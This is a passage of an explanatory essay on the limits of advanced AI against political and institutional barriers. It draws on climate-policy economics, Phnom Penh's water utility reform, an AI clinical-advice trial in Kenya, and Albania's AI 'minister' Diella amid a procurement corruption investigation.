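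The dialogue is an illustration, since Friedman wrote both parts. Its weakness is that his superintelligence offers only a plan. If it could also cut the $6 trillion bill to a fraction, governments would need much less willpower to pay it. The existing plan is also incomplete. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that almost half the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The unfinished technologies are held back partly by missing knowledge, and AI can help most with that. Friedman's argument is stronger for the other half, which engineers already know how to build.

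### When a lower cost replaces an agreement

Amodei takes a position between Schmidt's and Friedman's. He expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and he acknowledges that technology is not the only constraint on climate progress. But he thinks research with AI could make limiting climate change so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections would become "moot". Developing countries, which climate change will hurt most, would then be freer to grow their economies.

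Suppose ten countries of equal size can each make one cut in emissions. Each cut gives every country a benefit of 1, for a total of 10, but the country that makes the cut pays the whole cost.

Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 5, and each cut brings every country a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 4. If all ten act, each pays 5 and receives 10, so each gains 5. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9. Each country does better by staying out whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement, nobody cuts. This is a collective action problem in its simplest form. More information would not solve it, because the countries have the same reason to stay out even when they all understand the arithmetic.

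If the cost of cutting emissions falls to 0.9, a country that cuts them gains 0.1 even if no other country does. Each country then cuts emissions in its own interest, and no treaty is necessary.

| Cost of a cut | Net result for a country that cuts alone | Net result for each country if all ten cut | Gain from dropping out when the others cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −11 | −2 | 11 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | 4 |
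| 2 | −1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | −0.1 |

A cut that costs more than 10 is not worth making, even by agreement. If it costs between 1 and 10, all ten countries gain from an agreement, but each is tempted to break it. So if an invention lowers the cost from 5 to 2, the countries still need an agreement, but one becomes easier to reach. The gain from cheating falls from 4 to 1, so a milder penalty can deter it. The number of countries that must act together to come out ahead also falls, from six to three. Countries outside the group benefit for free, so governments would still argue about who should join.

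A large country receives more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts than a small one does, and a country with smoggy cities also gets cleaner air, so the cost at which a country would act alone varies.

The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker. At a cost of 0.9 the country gains overall, but the power company pays the 0.9 while the benefit of 1 is spread over all residents. The government therefore still has to tax, subsidise or regulate. Price alone makes companies and households switch only when the clean option is cheaper than the dirty one, which corresponds to a cost below zero. Clean power and lab-grown meat could reach that point because people pay for electricity and food. But a company that removes CO2 from the air mostly has nothing to sell unless a government pays for the service or requires it.

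### What cheap solar power and batteries achieved

Solar panels and lithium batteries have both become roughly 90 percent cheaper since 2010, so they offer a real test of Amodei's argument. TaiyangNews' *Ember*, a summary of the yearly review by the energy think tank Ember, reports that solar generation has grown more than tenfold since 2015 and doubles about every three years. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that solar alone met 75 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, while renewables overtook coal and fossil generation fell by 0.2 percent. Ember says this was the first such fall caused by a structural shift to clean power, since earlier ones followed economic crises or other one-off events.

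China accounted for more than half of the growth in solar, and fossil generation fell in both China and India. Neither country needed a binding international limit on its emissions to do this. Batteries have also weakened the old technical objection that the sun sets just as demand rises. In 2025 Chile and Australia installed enough batteries to move more than half of their new solar output to the evening, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

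Politics still played a large part in making solar power cheap. Germany guaranteed generous prices for it in the 2000s, when it was far too expensive to compete, and China supported its solar manufacturers. As factories made more panels, they learned to make them for less. If every government had waited for panels to become cheap before supporting them, the price would have fallen much more slowly. A few governments were enough to start this process, and the rest of the world benefited without needing an international agreement.

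Cheap solar power has done much less to close fossil plants. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that wind and solar energy grew fivefold over the past decade, but that coal also grew by 6 percent, oil by 9 percent and gas by 21 percent. In 2025 clean generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours and demand by 849, according to Argus Media. That left only 38 terawatt-hours, about 4 percent of the new clean power, to replace fossil generation. Coal still supplied a third of the world's electricity.

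An existing coal plant is hard to displace because its owner has already paid to build it. Suppose that electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, of which $50 repays the construction and $30 covers fuel and staff. Solar power at $40 is cheaper than electricity from a new coal plant, but once the plant is running, its owner compares $40 with $30 and keeps burning coal. To displace the plant, solar would have to fall below $30, or a government would have to tax the coal or order the plant to close. The plant's workers and owners would then lose money and would probably resist or demand compensation.

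Grids and permits are another limit. Operators sometimes switch off wind and solar farms because the grid cannot use their power. AI can help by forecasting supply and demand and getting more capacity out of existing lines, which the IEA says can offset part of the slow and costly work of expanding the grid. But new lines are still necessary, and they need permits and the consent of the people who live along the route. The AI industry has run into the same obstacle. Grid connections in the United States are so slow that some data centre developers plan to burn gas on site. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

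Electricity is also only part of the problem, because cheaper solar panels do little to stop farmers from clearing forest. The latest Global Carbon Budget, which CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* summarises, projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, partly because of solar and wind and partly because the conflict in Iran has disrupted oil supplies. Yet total CO2 emissions, which include those from deforestation and other land-use changes, are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

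### How much AI could save

*AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimates the effect of today's AI tools on emissions. The tools include systems that spot methane leaks in satellite images, controls that cut the energy used to heat and cool a building by around 10 percent, and software that improves the fuel mix in cement production. Stern and colleagues used a different method to study power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. The IEA's 2026 update gives a figure for energy rather than emissions.

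| Estimate | Possible yearly saving by 2035 | Emissions from data centres and AI in 2035 | Barriers that the estimate assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 | About a quarter of the saving in the main case, a third if AI grows fast | Poor access to data, missing skills and digital equipment, regulation, social resistance |
| Stern and colleagues, 2025 | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes | Limits of the grid, reluctance to give up meat and private cars, political opposition |
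| IEA, 2026 | 13 exajoules, about 3 percent of final energy use | About 0.35 billion tonnes | Missing skills, scattered data, worries about privacy and cybersecurity |

The first two savings are not directly comparable, because the IEA counts only existing tools in the energy system, while Stern and colleagues also include food and better products. The IEA, quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), says the reductions could be far larger than data-centre emissions but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". By its figures, about a quarter of the potential saving would cancel out the emissions from data centres, so Schmidt's narrower bet could succeed even if companies adopt the tools slowly. But the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal.

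The larger estimate depends heavily on what people eat. Of the 5.4 billion tonnes at its upper end, 3 billion come from replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. Stern and colleagues assume that AI finds proteins with better taste and texture and brings every product down to the price of the meat or dairy it replaces. Alternatives then reach 27 to 50 percent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. Their model of adoption includes price, appeal and ease of access, but not government protection of cattle farmers. Another 1.8 billion tonnes come from power, where AI raises the output of existing wind and solar capacity by up to 20 percent. Better forecasts help to schedule that output, but they don't add capacity to a power line that is already full.

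Stern and colleagues also use a generous baseline, which assumes that governments will keep the climate pledges they have announced. If governments break those pledges, emissions will be higher than the study suggests, even with AI's help. The study also leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. The IEA gives the example of passengers who leave public transport for self-driving cars. AI that helps polluting industries, such as software for finding oil, is not counted either. However, the study could also underestimate the savings, because it covers only three sectors and excludes any effect of AI on investment or policymaking.

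AGI could do more than either estimate suggests, because the IEA excludes breakthroughs and Stern and colleagues consider AI in its current form. More capable AI might also remove some of the barriers. Energy companies surveyed for the IEA's 2026 update named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle, and an AI that does skilled computer work would supply those skills. But it would not settle who may see a factory's data or whether a regulator lets software control part of the grid.

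### The cost of waiting

CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and warming depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted. A coal plant that closes in 2036 instead of 2026 adds ten more years of emissions, and closing it does not remove that CO2 from the atmosphere. Waiting therefore does more harm than it would with a problem that stays the same size.

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimates how much CO2 the world can still emit while keeping warming within a given limit. From January 2026, the remaining budget was 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. At about 43 billion tonnes a year, the 1.5°C budget runs out in roughly four years. The table shows how a ten-year wait would affect the other two budgets if emissions stay level during the wait and then fall to zero in a straight line.

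| Limit on warming | Years to reach zero if cuts start in 2026 | Years to reach zero if cuts start in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7°C | 24 | 4 |
| 2°C | 49 | 29 |

Schmidt may well be right that the world will miss its goals, but further emissions will still do harm. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.38°C in 2025 and is adding about 0.27°C a decade, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. If 1.5°C is out of reach, 1.7°C is still safer than 2°C. Friedman adds that changes sustain themselves beyond certain tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and that even a superintelligence that invented fusion could not stop them. Nobody knows exactly where those points lie, which makes it riskier to count on reversing the damage later.

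Carbon removal is the main way to reverse the effects of delaying emissions cuts. Ten more years of emissions at today's rate would add about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even at an optimistic $100 a tonne, removing it would cost $43 trillion. AI might bring the price down much further, but governments would still have to divide the bill, and each would gain by leaving it to the others. A government that postpones cuts to avoid a hard negotiation may only be replacing it with another over who pays for removal.

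A reasonable bet on later AI therefore has to assume four things beyond the arrival of AGI. The AI must come soon enough, and its inventions must make clean options cheaper than dirty ones in steel, farming and aviation as well as in electricity. Companies must then build them quickly, despite the same queues for grid connections and permits. Somebody must also pay to remove the emissions of the waiting years, or people must live with the damage. If each condition had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. They are not fully independent, since a very capable AI would improve the odds of several at once, but no AI can make governments share the cost. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that aligned superintelligence will solve some, but not all, of the problems that AI itself creates.

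Whether it makes sense to wait for better technology also depends on the source of emissions. Cutting emissions from long-distance flights is still very expensive, so a government could reasonably fund research now and wait to replace the fleet. But if a utility is about to build a coal plant when solar power with batteries would do the same job for less, waiting saves no money and commits the country to decades of emissions.

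## City water supply: when the solution is known

Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, opened its first water treatment plant in 1895. Engineers have long known how to design and run a good city water system, yet many poor cities still lack one. City water is therefore a harder test of the claims for AGI than disease, where researchers often don't know what would work.

Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, an essay from October 2025, recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who said that AGI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama assumes for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive. He then lists the people who would still stand in the way:

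- Residents do not want to pay the higher bills that come with a new system.
- Unionised water workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation.
- Business owners do not want crews to tear up the streets for new pipes.
- The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes.
- "Water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. They carry weapons and will use them on anyone who interferes.

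A superintelligent machine might understand all this, he writes, "but it will have no way of overcoming them".

### Two claims about intelligence

Fukuyama claims that a lack of intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on economic growth today. A binding constraint is the shortage that limits a result, like the lack of planes in Amodei's air force example. He also makes the stronger claim that even a future superintelligence could not get past the people who block a water system.

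The stronger claim does not follow from the first. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many such limits eventually, and a very good planner might find a way to pay for water without giving many people reason to oppose it. Fukuyama comes close to conceding this when he writes that what is missing is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X", which intelligence can at least help to write.

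His evidence for the first claim is that humans collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before, but a city can use only the part it can hire. In 1992 Phnom Penh's water utility had five engineers, and only three technicians who could connect a meter.

### Phnom Penh before and after

The Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh in 1975 and destroyed the water utility's records. Biswas and Tortajada (2009), in *Water Supply of Phnom Penh*, describe what was left of the utility by the early 1990s. About 80 percent of the staff worked less than two hours a day, for $15 to $20 a month. Some stole the alum the utility needed to treat water and sold it in the market. Others sold illegal connections to the main pipe for $5,000 each. The army, the ministries and senior officials paid nothing for their water.

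Ek Sonn Chan, an electrical engineer, took over the utility in 1993. His first government job after the Khmer Rouge fell had been as a butcher in a state abattoir. The table shows the change over the next 11 years, using figures from *Phnom Penh Water Story* (Biswas, Sachdeva and Tortajada, 2021). "Lost water" is water the utility produced but earned nothing from, because of leaks, theft or missing bills.

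| Measure | 1993 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost water | 72% | 14.1% |
| Population covered | 50% | 85% |
| Hours of supply a day | 10 | 24 |
| Connections | 26,881 | 121,522 |
| Connections with a meter | 12% | 100% |
| Bills collected | 50% | 99.9% |
| Staff per 1,000 connections | 22 | 4 |
| Illegal connections found in a year | More than 300 | Fewer than 5 |

By 2008 losses had fallen to 6.2 percent. Prices also rose, from 166 riels (about 7 US cents) per cubic metre in 1993. From 1997 households paid 300 riels per cubic metre for the first 15 cubic metres a month and up to 1,260 for heavy use. In 2001 the lowest rate rose to 550.

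Coverage in 1993 is the least certain figure. The foreword to *Phnom Penh Water Story* gives 20 percent, and Water Knowledge Hub gives 40 percent. The utility served 215,000 people that year, about 53 percent of the city's residents or 31 percent with the suburbs included, so different boundaries may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the other figures come from the utility's records. Biswas and Tortajada, who also interviewed customers, judged them reliable after doing their own checks. Outside accountants audited the finances from 1997.

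### Management, political protection and money

Ek Sonn Chan first had to find out who his customers were. A French consultancy was going to spend two years surveying half of one district. He instead borrowed 100 underemployed city workers and trained them, and they surveyed the whole city in a year. They found 13,901 households that received water without being billed, and 12,980 that were billed for water they didn't receive, many of which had been paying.

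Ek Sonn Chan then changed employees' incentives. They had to pay for their own water. If a meter reader missed an illegal connection and a colleague found it, the utility penalised the reader and rewarded the colleague. Pay rose more than tenfold between 1994 and 2004, and he dismissed corrupt employees, including one from a powerful family. However, he did not need the mass layoffs that Fukuyama's unionised workers fear. The staffing ratios in the table imply that the workforce shrank only from about 590 to 490, because the number of connections more than quadrupled.

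The price rise was also easier to accept than it sounds. A 1996 Asian Development Bank survey found that households with a connection paid about 10,400 riels a month, and the proposed tariff would double that to 21,300, or 1.5 percent of their income. Households that bought water from a neighbour were paying 37,100 riels, over 11 percent of their income, and would pay 5,600 once the utility connected them. Only 42 percent of households had a connection, so the reform promised much cheaper water for most of the city. The utility also improved its service before it raised the price.

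The water sellers lost their customers, and those whom Biswas and Tortajada interviewed accepted it calmly. The armed resistance came from the state's own army. When the utility tried to make the army pay, an officer held a gun to Ek Sonn Chan's head. *On tap* (McPherson, 2013) reports his account of a three-star general, protected by 30 bodyguards, who had no water meter.

He could stand up to such men because the prime minister backed him, declaring publicly in 1997 that every person and institution must pay for water. A 1996 government decree had already given the utility control over its operations and the power to hire, fire and set pay. But formal independence was not enough, since the utility had also been autonomous on paper from 1988 to 1991 and had lost money every year until the city took back control.

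Foreign donors supplied the money. In 1993 the utility could not even afford alum and chlorine, so Japan paid $50,000 for a year's supply. Japan also funded a master plan, which kept later donors' projects from conflicting. Biswas and colleagues count $110 million in grants before 1997, about $160 for each person living in the city and its suburbs in 1993. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank then lent money on the condition that water charges would cover costs. Cambodia largely met this condition, although Biswas and Tortajada observe that many governments break such promises once the loan arrives.

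Production figures give a rough idea of how much each part mattered. Between 1993 and 2008, the utility's output grew 4.4 times, from 19.6 to 85.5 million cubic metres a year. The share it did not lose grew 3.4 times, from 28 to about 94 percent. Together these increased the water it could charge for about fifteenfold. If the share lost had stayed at its 1993 level, the utility could have charged for less than a third as much water from the new and repaired plants. Donors also paid for many of the new pipes, so the lower losses were not due to management alone.

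Economic growth, which averaged 8.4 percent a year from 1994 to 2006, also helped. But Cambodia's other public bodies operated in the same economy, and Biswas and Tortajada found that none performed nearly as well as the utility. According to the Japanese aid agency JICA, a major donor with an interest in reporting success, former employees later took over water utilities in eight provincial cities and turned them around. If so, the skills and habits developed in Phnom Penh could work elsewhere.

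### What an AI adviser could have supplied

The table divides the main steps of the reform into work an AI adviser could plausibly have done and things that had to come from elsewhere.

| Step | Possible work for an AI adviser | What it still required |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the customers | Match addresses with bills and connections | 100 people to visit every house |
| Setting prices | Analyse the survey and design the rates | The prime minister's approval and a service worth paying for |
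| Cutting losses | Work out where pipes leak and which meter readings look false | Meters, new pipes and repair crews |
| Changing staff behaviour | Design training, bonuses and penalties | Money for salaries and the authority to dismiss people |
| Charging the army and officials | Calculate what they owe | A prime minister willing to back the utility against them |

The utility had only five engineers, so it would have gained a lot from the work in the middle column. Good advice might also have prevented an expensive mistake. From 1995 the utility sold subsidised water to representatives of poor communities, who were supposed to resell it at a fair price. Most charged 10 to 20 times what they had paid, which an adviser with a basic grasp of monopoly could have predicted. The utility later connected poor households directly and now pays 30 to 100 percent of their connection fees.

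A more capable AI might also have helped with the politics. It could have shown the prime minister that reliable water would be popular, or told residents how much more they were paying than their connected neighbours. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* argues for this kind of AI, which gives citizens and institutions better tools without claiming to solve politics for them. "No way of overcoming them" is therefore too strong, because advice can change what powerful people see as their interest.

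But the prime minister could also have sided with the generals. Biswas and colleagues ask why cities such as Delhi, Dhaka and Lagos, with far more expertise and money than Phnom Penh had in 1993, have not achieved the same. Biswas and Tortajada answer that the knowledge has been available for years, but leadership and political will are missing. If they are right, Fukuyama's claim about the present holds for those cities. Phnom Penh shows that people with enough power can overcome the obstacles he lists, but it is much weaker evidence that an adviser without power could do so.

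### Amodei's AI finance ministers

Amodei is optimistic that AI could speed up the growth of whole economies, though he is less confident about this than about biology. Several East Asian countries grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century because their planners chose a few key policies, such as promoting exports and resisting the temptation to live off natural resources. Amodei infers that such decisions have high returns to intelligence, and thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed that growth.

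His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 per person. At 20 percent a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400, close to China's level, after ten. Catching up would therefore take nearly the full decade, or longer after accounting for population growth. With only the 10 percent from better decisions, income would reach about $5,200 after ten years.

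East Asia's record shows that good decisions matter, but not that governments elsewhere failed for lack of good ideas. Economists have discussed export-led growth for decades. If a minister protects an inefficient factory because his family owns it, better advice on exports won't change his mind. But knowing the general strategy doesn't settle which industries to support or when to stop, so governments that want to get this right could still gain a lot from better judgement.

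Amodei raises several of these difficulties himself. He writes that corruption makes countries poorer and poverty leads to more corruption, so any AI-driven plan must take it into account. AI might help, for example by detecting procurement fraud, a job Albania has given to an AI minister. He also doubts that AI could plan an entire economy, and does not think governments will or should hand it their economic policy. His AI finance ministers would therefore have to be advisers or hold only limited powers.

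He also asks how governments in developing countries could come to adopt such systems without losing their right to self-determination. He expects some to be sceptical, though others may be enthusiastic. Phnom Penh's donors faced a version of this problem and attached conditions to their loans, which the Cambodian government could refuse only by giving up the money. A country that depends on foreign AI for its growth might be in a similar position.

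Some technologies spread without a government plan. Amodei's example is the mobile phone, which people across sub-Saharan Africa bought without help from charities. But one household cannot buy a city water network. People in Phnom Penh without a connection got water from neighbours, vendors, rivers and wells, at roughly eight or nine times the utility's price per cubic metre. AI might make small pumps and filters much cheaper, which would help such households even if the utility never improved.

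### Better advice in Kenyan clinics

A trial in Kenya tested whether AI advice to front-line staff improves the results of a service that already functions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Penda's clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, type their notes into an electronic record. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, checks the notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice and red if the clinician should review something, but the clinician decides what to do.

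An earlier study of the tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The later trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, also measured what happened to them. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it.

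Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that clinicians with the tool wrote more complete notes, chose more appropriate diagnoses and made sounder treatment plans. Experts judged more than 90 percent of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

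The trial could have missed a benefit to patients. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. A rough calculation, which ignores that each clinician saw many patients, gives a range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 points more. The tool could therefore have prevented almost a fifth of failures without the trial detecting it. Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). The child may need surgery, so the benefit of that alert also depends on a specialist, medicines and possibly an operating theatre.

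The trial cannot show how much such local capacity mattered, because it did not compare well-equipped clinics with poorly equipped ones. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* provides more direct evidence on human support. It reports on a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food and health benefits. In a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot, the chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Yet use tended to decline, and the evaluators concluded that caseworkers need continuing support from their organisations to keep using it.

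## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI "minister" called Diella would take over public procurement, the process by which a government buys goods, building works and services from private firms. This was a bolder arrangement than the one in Kenya, where clinicians could ignore the AI's advice. Officials can take bribes or favour their relatives, and Rama argued that technology has no friends to favour.

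Albania had good reasons to try something new. It hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU demands progress against corruption. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper by Brojka (2026) for the European Movement Albania, reports that the country ranks 91st out of 182 on Transparency International's corruption index. Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is hard because everyone has personal connections.

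### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. At first it answered questions in text and guided people through the forms. A few months later it became a talking avatar in traditional northern Albanian dress, as Anliker describes in a Swiss newspaper. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI runs the state's digital systems and reports directly to Rama.

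On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella to his Socialist Party as a member of his next cabinet. Diella would assess every bid independently and help make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Arab News' *The first AI government minister* describes the job as overseeing and allocating all public tenders.

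Diella has a minister's title but no minister's powers, because Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet on 15 September, the German broadcaster DW reports. Article 2 of his decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". (Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, dates the decree to 19 September.)

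Parliament voted on the new government on 18 September. Opposition members banged their fists on their desks and shouted over Rama, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), the party also asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer as an answer. It later took the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

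Rama has said that his government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. That is an adviser's role, which is hard to reconcile with a minister that allocates all tenders.

### What Diella has done in procurement

There is no public evidence that Diella has scored a bid or picked a winner in a real tender. The table separates what officials announced from what existed at the time.

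| Date | Announcement | State of the procurement system |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Diella will take charge of public tenders | A chatbot on e-Albania |
| January 2026 | Diella will soon summarise bids and assess which bidder is best qualified | Not yet in use |
| September 2026 | The project is "still in development" | Officials have only just drafted the technical specifications |
| November 2026 | A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella | Gjoni has yet to appear |

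The September 2026 entry is what Reida Kashta, head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year after its appointment (El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026)). Brojka expects AKSHI to buy a different AI system for procurement and describes Rama's announcements as political communication bordering on public relations. In November Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing, but only in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

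Albanian law does allow some use of AI. In 2024, before Diella existed, parliament amended the procurement law so that AI could help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders when a bidder complains, and monitor contracts. None of these uses gives AI a general power to choose winners. Brojka finds the amendments permissive and vague. They do not explain how officials should choose or check a system, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

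Newspapers have nevertheless reported that Diella improved procurement. Jakes, in the January 2026 New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, attributes this finding to experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, and Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption* repeats it. Zweers, Bechev and colleagues (2025) report no such finding in the original analysis, *Albania’s EU Accession Sprint*. They write that Albania installed an AI minister "to enhance the efficiency and impartiality" of procurement decisions, which describes the purpose of the appointment. In the same passage they call Albania's implementation of EU procurement standards "problematic". They based their analysis on a visit to Tirana in early October 2025, less than four weeks after Rama's announcement, and did not measure Diella's effects.

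The better evidence in Diella's favour concerns its original role. Jakes reports that it helps people apply online for documents and appointments, a process that used to involve bribes. Much of the improvement is due to the e-Albania portal, which already spared people many meetings with officials before Diella was introduced, but Diella may extend that benefit by making the portal easier to use.

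Jakes also writes that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has reduced, because its job is to prevent corruption rather than detect it. Prevention is hard to measure, but once a system is scoring real bids, the government could test its effect by assigning some tenders to it at random and leaving the rest to officials, then comparing prices, the number of bidders and the share of appeals that succeed.

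### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, said it suspected a criminal group of rigging AKSHI's tenders. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were under house arrest. Prosecutors were also looking for two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, whom they regard as the group's central figures.

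Prosecutors allege that the group decided in advance which companies would win and inflated the value of the tenders. They suspect Karçanaj and Delibashi of using unlawful tender criteria to favour certain companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. In a December statement summarised by the newspaper Tirana Times, SPAK accused the suspects of using threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. It also accused three other businessmen of taking part in sham bidding and issuing fictitious invoices. A deputy director of the Tirana police is among the suspects.

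The case has grown since then. It covered 12 tenders in March 2026 (NOA's *SPAK vijon hetimet për tenderat e AKSHI-t* (2026)) and 19 by late August, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million (Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026)). In April a court ordered the seizure of about 52 properties and bank accounts worth some €40 million (Telegrafi's *SPAK sekuestron rreth 52 prona dhe llogari bankare* (2026)).

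In August 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published further details of the allegations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises them. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. OCCRP noted that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone.

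Police arrested Agasi in the coastal city of Durrës on 26 August. In September a court suspended the head of the intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, and put her under house arrest. Prosecutors are investigating whether she helped a suspect and disclosed secret information, according to Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026). Agasi, Karçanaj and Delibashi deny the accusations, according to Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026). The accusations remain unproven, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

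In a separate case, SPAK has charged Belinda Balluku, until recently deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, over nine alleged episodes of tender-rigging, including one on a €190 million road tunnel project. The tenders were worth around €1.2 billion in total by press estimates, about twenty times as much as the AKSHI tenders (Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges* (2026)). Balluku denies wrongdoing.

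### Where a rigged tender goes wrong

Even if Diella or its successor could score bids perfectly and nobody could bribe it, fraud could still enter at any of the other five stages of a tender.

| Stage | How AI could help | How fraud could get around an honest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Compare the order with existing stock and past spending | An official orders something useless because a friend sells it |
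| Specification | Compare the requirements and estimated price with those of similar tenders | The requirements fit only one company, or the estimated price is far too high |
| Bids | Find bidders with the same owner or nearly identical documents | Sham bidders imitate competition, or threats keep real rivals away |
| Scoring | Apply the same criteria to every bid | A company submits false references |
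| Contract | Compare the contract with the winning bid and flag unusual changes | Threats make a losing company drop its appeal, or officials raise the price after the award |
| Delivery | Check invoices, deadlines and photographs | An inspector signs for work that nobody did |

The allegations against AKSHI's leaders and contractors mostly concern the criteria, estimated values, sham bidders and appeals rather than the scoring. If the allegations are true, an impartial scorer would have received tenders that others had already rigged, and its clean record would have made the results look fair.

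The criteria matter most, because they determine what counts as a good bid. In the following invented tender for computers, firm A offers a lower price but has only half the required experience. The lowest bid earns full marks for price, and a bid 25 percent higher earns four-fifths of them.

| Bidder | Price | Score if price counts for 80 points and experience for 20 | Score if price counts for 40 points and experience for 60 |
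|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €800,000 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Firm B | €1,000,000 | 64 + 20 = 84 | 32 + 60 = 92 |

The scorer makes no mistake in either column, but firm A wins under the first set of weights and firm B under the second. An official who wants firm B to win only has to choose the second set, at a cost to the state of €200,000. Bad faith is also hard to prove, because an honest official might value experience just as highly. AI could show that the weights are unusual for a computer purchase, but somebody would still have to decide whether the reason for them is good.

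An incorruptible scorer would still be useful. Officials often mark bids against loose standards such as "sufficient", which lets them favour a company without breaking a rule. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thinks AI could guide evaluators towards more objective, numerical marks and limit outside influence by recording who has access to the documents. Where bribes mainly buy generous marks, these changes could prevent a lot of fraud.

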